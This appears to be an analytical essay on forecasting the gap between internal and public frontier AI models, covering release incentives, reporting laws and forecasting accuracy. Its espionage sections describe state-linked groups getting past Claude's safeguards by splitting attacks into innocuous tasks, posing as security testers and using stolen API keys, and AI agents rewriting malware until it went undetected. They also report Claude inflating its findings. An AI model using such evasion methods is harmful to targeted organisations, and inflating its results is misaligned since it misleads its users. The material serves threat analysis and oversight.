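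In September 2026, AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous questions with a million-dollar prize each, and by October it had solved hundreds of other open problems (Todd, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, 2026). In early December, an internal OpenAI model disproved a major conjecture about four-dimensional spheres, according to GeekRadar (*OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere*, 2026). Two days earlier, Anthropic had posted a paper in which one of its internal models settled an old problem about infinite-dimensional spaces.

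Each result shows the least that the best internal models can do on the day it appears. To measure their lead, a forecaster also needs the date when a public model can do the same thing. That date will be hard to establish because later models may have been trained on the published proof, so it is fairer to test public models on new problems of similar difficulty. The number of attempts also matters, since one success in a thousand expensive attempts suggests a smaller lead than one in ten. Anthropic and OpenAI also found encryption weaknesses with unreleased models, which is further evidence of a gap, but the companies have withheld the exact dates.

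### Why the gap may stay short or grow

Customers give companies a strong reason to release models quickly. *Teams are moving to new models* (Cawley, 2026) reports that, in data from the web-hosting company Vercel, AI models have a half-life of six weeks and most traffic goes to models less than two months old. Vercel's customers are mostly software developers, who can switch models more easily than most businesses, so the pressure to release quickly is probably weaker elsewhere.

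Free rivals also limit how long a company can profit from an old product while keeping a better one to itself. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how many days open-weight models took to reach scores that closed models had already achieved. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026 on a broader index.

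In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, Patel (2026) expects the gap to widen anyway. To release a model, a company has to build misuse filters and user interfaces, arrange secure hosting with cloud partners, deal with lawyers and the press, and train the model for tasks such as making slides. None of this helps a company that wants the model mainly for AI research. Patel argues that such a company could earn far more in the long run by reaching superintelligence first than by selling today's models. It may also fear that the public and the government will react badly if each new release puts more people out of work. Even if the gap stays the same number of months, the difference in capability will grow as progress speeds up.

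Some evidence suggests that keeping a model back is already valuable. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding product, Codex, as saying that the Astra model was probably the company's biggest competitive advantage before its general release, and that it had brought some plans forward by six months. Sottiaux was publicly boasting about his own company's product, and saving six months on a plan is not the same as having a six-month lead in models. But his claim fits Patel's account of the incentives.

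Safety problems have also delayed releases. In September 2026 Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, after disappointing results in alignment tests. A later version came out in November. Government pressure could also delay releases, through the 30-day review in the June executive order or the limits on codebreaking research that the NSA was considering in December.

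Measures that all seem to slow AI can affect the gap in different ways. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, announced three for Anthropic:

- The company has delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, gives the delay as at least six weeks, from November to January. This slows the internal frontier, so it narrows the gap if releases continue.
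- Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help improve the next one. Amodei wants a legal wait of 60 to 90 days. A wait of this kind limits what a company does with an internal model but does not bring the public any closer to having it.
- The company has paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. This widens the gap for as long as research continues.

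Patel would change the legal proposal so that a model has to be in public use for at least 90 days before a company can use it to build its successor. Under that rule, companies could not keep the models they use for AI research secret, although newer models might still be unreleased.

The evidence is better for the argument that competition keeps a leading company's best internal model only a short time ahead of the best public one, because that argument is based on what customers and rivals already do. Patel's argument is mostly a prediction, but Anthropic's pause is a real example of what he describes. A reasonable estimate of the gap at the end of 2026 is about four months, with a plausible range from almost nothing to nine months.

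### Spying with AI

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed that somebody was using Claude to break into computer networks. It published its findings two months later in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) and attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the intrusions succeeded.

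A human operator chose each target. The group's software then split the attack into small technical tasks and gave them to several copies of Claude, which scanned the target's network, looked for flaws, wrote exploits, tested stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data. Each task looked legitimate on its own. The operators also told Claude they worked for security companies and were testing their clients' defences. They stepped in mainly to approve the move from scanning to attack, the use of stolen passwords and the choice of which data to take.

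Anthropic estimates that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, inferring this from the pattern and speed of the requests, which peaked at several a second, faster than anyone could type them. The figure measures effort rather than importance. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and giving the approval required for the break-in.

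The group was not especially advanced in other respects. It relied overwhelmingly on free security-testing tools, and the code it wrote itself mostly connected those tools to Claude. Claude sometimes exaggerated its results by reporting passwords that did not work or presenting public information as a secret discovery, so the operators had to check everything.

Anthropic noticed the campaign because it went on for so long. Anthropic then spent ten days working out the campaign's extent, banning accounts as it found them and warning the victims. A group that made fewer requests, or spread them over more accounts and several companies' models, might have escaped notice.

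Later cases show the method spreading. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One group, GTG-20006, appears to be the Russian espionage group that others call Midnight Blizzard. It targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and stole the software of a drone vision system. Its AI agents monitored whether security products could detect its malware and, when one could, rewrote the malware until it went undetected.

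Another group, GTG-10007, consisted of Chinese speakers who probably lived in Changsha, at least two of them undergraduates. They targeted about 50 organisations and ran an automated search for flaws in security products and network devices. One of their workflows produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. Anthropic calls this espionage but does not say that a government directed it. If students can do this with a commercial model, the skill shown in an operation is now weaker evidence that a state is behind it.

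A third group tried to get a model that nobody outside Anthropic was supposed to have. GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal, broke into an AI supplier's testing system and stole its keys for paid access to several companies' models. It then attacked about 30 AI companies in four days, partly to get a pre-release version of Claude. Anthropic says every attempt failed, but it can only know about the attempts it detected.

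### What providers can't see

Anthropic can observe only the use of its own models. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* describes data on 832 accounts that misused Claude, 67.3 per cent of which used AI to write malware. The law firm warns that more sophisticated attackers may choose open-weight models or other providers, in which case the data describe the less careful attackers.

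A state that runs an open-weight model on its own machines leaves no record with any provider, but it gives up some capability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag in hacking at six to seven months as of October 2026, longer than the lag on its general index. A model that is months behind can still be dangerous. The same page reports that GLM 5.3, an open-weight Chinese model, wrote working exploits for six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each, by using security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users.

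When outsiders learn of AI use only through commercial providers, reported use can fall while actual use rises. Suppose a state runs 100 AI-assisted operations in one year, 60 of them on commercial services, and providers catch a third of those 60. Outsiders hear of 20. The next year the state runs 150 operations, but only 30 on commercial services. If providers still catch a third, outsiders hear of 10, half as many as the year before, even though the state ran 50% more operations.

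Stolen keys cause a similar problem on commercial services, because the provider sees the activity under an innocent customer's name. Anthropic describes a French-speaking activist who used stolen keys to attack European political parties for a month.

Traces on victims' networks are the best evidence about models that states run privately. Several operations a second on a network suggest automation, whichever model is responsible. In July 2026 Microsoft described how attackers had redirected hotel guests' internet traffic to deliver malware, a method that Anthropic later linked to GTG-20006. Microsoft and Anthropic had each seen part of one group's work. If each company published a list of such operations, a forecaster could estimate the total from the overlap, but the estimate would be too low because the two already share intelligence, which increases the overlap.

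Only one case of misuse that Anthropic reported involved its Fable or Mythos models, and it was a case of distillation, in which somebody trains another model on a better model's answers. This is weak evidence that states lack access to models that good, because Anthropic's extra safeguards on Fable and Mythos gave attackers a reason to use other models, and a state with its own equivalent wouldn't need Anthropic's.

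### Tests, outside evaluators and insiders

A capability test establishes only the minimum a model can do, as Huang and Yang's result with Gemini shows. Tests of a public model can also miss abilities of the internal version. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that companies often use "helpful-only" versions internally, which comply with any request. Employees can also let a model read private code, start training runs and direct other AI systems. A company's internal system can therefore be more capable than its public one even when both use the same underlying model.

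Outside evaluators can examine models before release, but the public often learns little about how much access they had. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a list miclchen compiled with the help of an AI model, notes that many companies had outsiders test a model without disclosing how long the testing lasted. Such tests establish a minimum estimate of what a model can do, and that minimum is lower after a short test of an early version than after a long test of the final one.

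Deeper access produces better evidence. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno et al., 2026) describes how David Rein of METR spent three weeks testing some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. His tests examined the company's safeguards, not how capable its best model was. An evaluator can assess both only if the company agrees to give the necessary access.

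Amodei admits that, in Anthropic's long reports on its models, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). He has since proposed principles for legislation, one of which is to place evaluators inside companies with access like an employee's (Mowshowitz 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). These evaluators could notice a model that nobody had told them about, but they could not monitor companies outside the scheme or secret state programmes.

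Whistleblowers can reveal information that a company left out of its reports. California's SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, and requires large developers to provide an anonymous channel for concerns. Kwon and Casper note that whistleblowing depends on insiders who recognise a problem, understand that it matters to regulators and accept the risk to their careers. An engineer who knows only that an internal model is six months ahead may see nothing to report, since a long lead is not illegal.

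### What the reporting laws require

Several laws now require companies to tell officials something about internal use. The requirements are narrower than a forecaster would like.

| Law | Duties that bear on internal use | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Regular summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments; incident reports within 15 days | No independent check on the summaries |
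| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Quarterly summaries; incident reports within 72 hours; developers must register | The register lists companies, not their internal models |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028 | No audits until 2028 |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | A safety framework; reports of serious incidents at any stage of a model's life | Detailed model reports are due only when a model goes on the market |

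The California and New York laws are the most explicit about internal use. Both require large developers to explain how they assess catastrophic risk from it, and to review those assessments before they use a model "extensively internally". Neither law defines "extensively". In California, developers must submit summaries of these assessments every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set, according to Mayer Brown (2025).

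Even quarterly summaries may come too late. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview for 42 days before selected outsiders got it. A company that reports every 91 days has a 46 per cent chance of issuing a report within a given 42-day period. Internal models can also improve continuously between reports, and the company decides which changes are large enough to disclose.

Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains that stealing a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident in California if it results in death or injury. This definition leaves out the theft that would matter most to a forecaster, in which a foreign agency secretly copies the weights and hurts nobody. The company might not have to report such a theft under that heading, even though it would suddenly increase the agency's capabilities.

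Illinois's frontier AI law is the first in any state to require annual independent audits of large developers, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits could check what companies say about their internal models, if the auditors look beyond the released ones.

European law may cover internal models too, because the AI Act applies to systems that a company puts into service "for own use". Under the code of practice, a company has to update its report on a model when the model's capabilities change materially, for example because it gains new tools, but the company judges which changes are material. For a purely internal model, Kwon and Casper expect regulators to receive mainly a high-level description of the company's safety process.

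Most of this information is confidential. Starting on 1 January 2027, California's emergency office must publish an annual report on the incidents it has reviewed, but California Legislature analysts describe its contents as anonymised and aggregated. Outsiders will learn roughly how many incidents there were, but little about which capabilities each company has.

Charnock and colleagues propose more useful disclosures. Each company would state how its internal models relate to its public ones, how the internal models score on a few tests of AI research ability, how long they work without human direction, and what share of the company's internal computing they use. Companies would update the scores after each major internal model or every 90 days, whichever came first. To protect business secrets, they could give the most sensitive details only to regulators or auditors, or publish them after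 a delay. A sharp rise in the share of computing that goes to internal models would be an early sign that a company had a capability it preferred not to release.

### How well people have forecast AI

Forecasting hidden AI also requires predicting the public frontier, which most people have recently underestimated. Todd compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and the advances they predicted within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

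| Subject | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32 per cent by the end of 2026 | 94 per cent by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23 per cent by the end of 2026 | 53 per cent by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task AI completes 80 per cent of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
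| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would first solve a problem on the level of a Millennium Prize in about 2054. AI seems to have done so less than two years after the survey. Todd had given a 7 per cent chance of this happening by the end of 2027.

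Todd blames two mistakes for his low forecasts. He was unsure whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also treated a rise from 2 to 4 per cent on a test as small, when it is better compared to a rise from 10 to 20 per cent, because both are doublings.

The timing of Todd's review exaggerates the pattern somewhat. In October, he scored many forecasts that ran until the end of December. A forecast can prove too low before its end date, but it can't prove too high until that date has passed. His own median forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026, for instance, may yet prove too high. But timing can't explain a miss as large as 94 per cent against a forecast of 32 per cent.

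Forecasts over shorter periods have done better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that median forecasts for the end of 2025 were mostly close to the results. On FrontierMath, forecasters expected 40 per cent and the result was 40.7. The clear exception was Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, where they expected 62 per cent and the best model scored 82. Anyone forecasting secret hacking tools should therefore be especially wary of low estimates for public ones.

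These forecasts underestimated public progress, but that doesn't justify raising every estimate of a hidden lead. Forecasters who underestimate public progress may still overestimate how far ahead the secret models are. Todd also says his forecasts became more accurate after he corrected his two mistakes at the end of 2025, so a permanent upward adjustment would overcorrect. It is better to use the latest measured trend for the public level and estimate the lead separately.

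### A monthly procedure

A forecaster can keep track of both gaps by recording the same few things each month:

- the best public scores for closed and open-weight models on one fixed set of tests, with the computing budget and whether safeguards were on
- any dated fact about an unreleased model, such as its first internal use, a result, a limited release or a delay
- any state operation that used AI, with the model, the tasks it did, who noticed and how
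- any sign that a company is moving computing power or staff from public products to internal work
- the forecaster's own probabilities, before reading the next month's news.

The estimate should have a floor, a middle and a ceiling. A workable convention is to use the median as the best estimate, and to allow a 5 per cent chance that the truth lies below the floor and a 5 per cent chance that it lies above the ceiling. The table uses the earlier example, in which the best public models can do tasks that take an expert 4 hours and this length doubles every 4.5 months. The state's best estimate is only illustrative.

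| Actor | Floor | Best estimate | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading company | 4 hours: no lead | 7 hours: 4 months ahead | 16 hours: 9 months ahead |
| Capable state | 1.4 hours: an open-weight model 7 months behind | 2.5 hours: 3 months behind | 7 hours: a copy of the company's internal model |

The best estimate for the company's model sets the upper limit of the forecast for the state. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the state has a copy of the company's best model or an equally capable model of its own, and a 50 per cent chance that the company's model can do tasks longer than 7 hours, then there is a 5 per cent chance that the state has a model that can do such tasks.

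Some events should lead forecasters to revise the forecast immediately rather than at the end of the month. It helps to decide beforehand what each event would change.

| Event | Revision |
|---|---|
| A leading company goes on improving its models but stops releasing them | Add up to a month to its lead for each month that this lasts |
| A company discloses when staff first used a model | Replace the assumed gap with the measured one |
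| Evidence emerges that a state has stolen a model | Raise that state's floor to the level of the stolen model |
| A better open-weight model appears | Raise the floor for every state that can run it |
| AI in a state's operation does something that no public model can do | Raise the best estimate, after checking how much people helped |
| A provider changes how it searches for misuse | Stop comparing its new counts with the old ones |

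At the end of 2026, Anthropic has paused general releases, which widens the gap between its internal and public models, but it has also delayed its next large training run until January, which slows that widening. Until then, adding a full month to the estimated gap for each month of the pause would probably be too much. Once the new run starts, the estimate should rise faster if releases are still paused.
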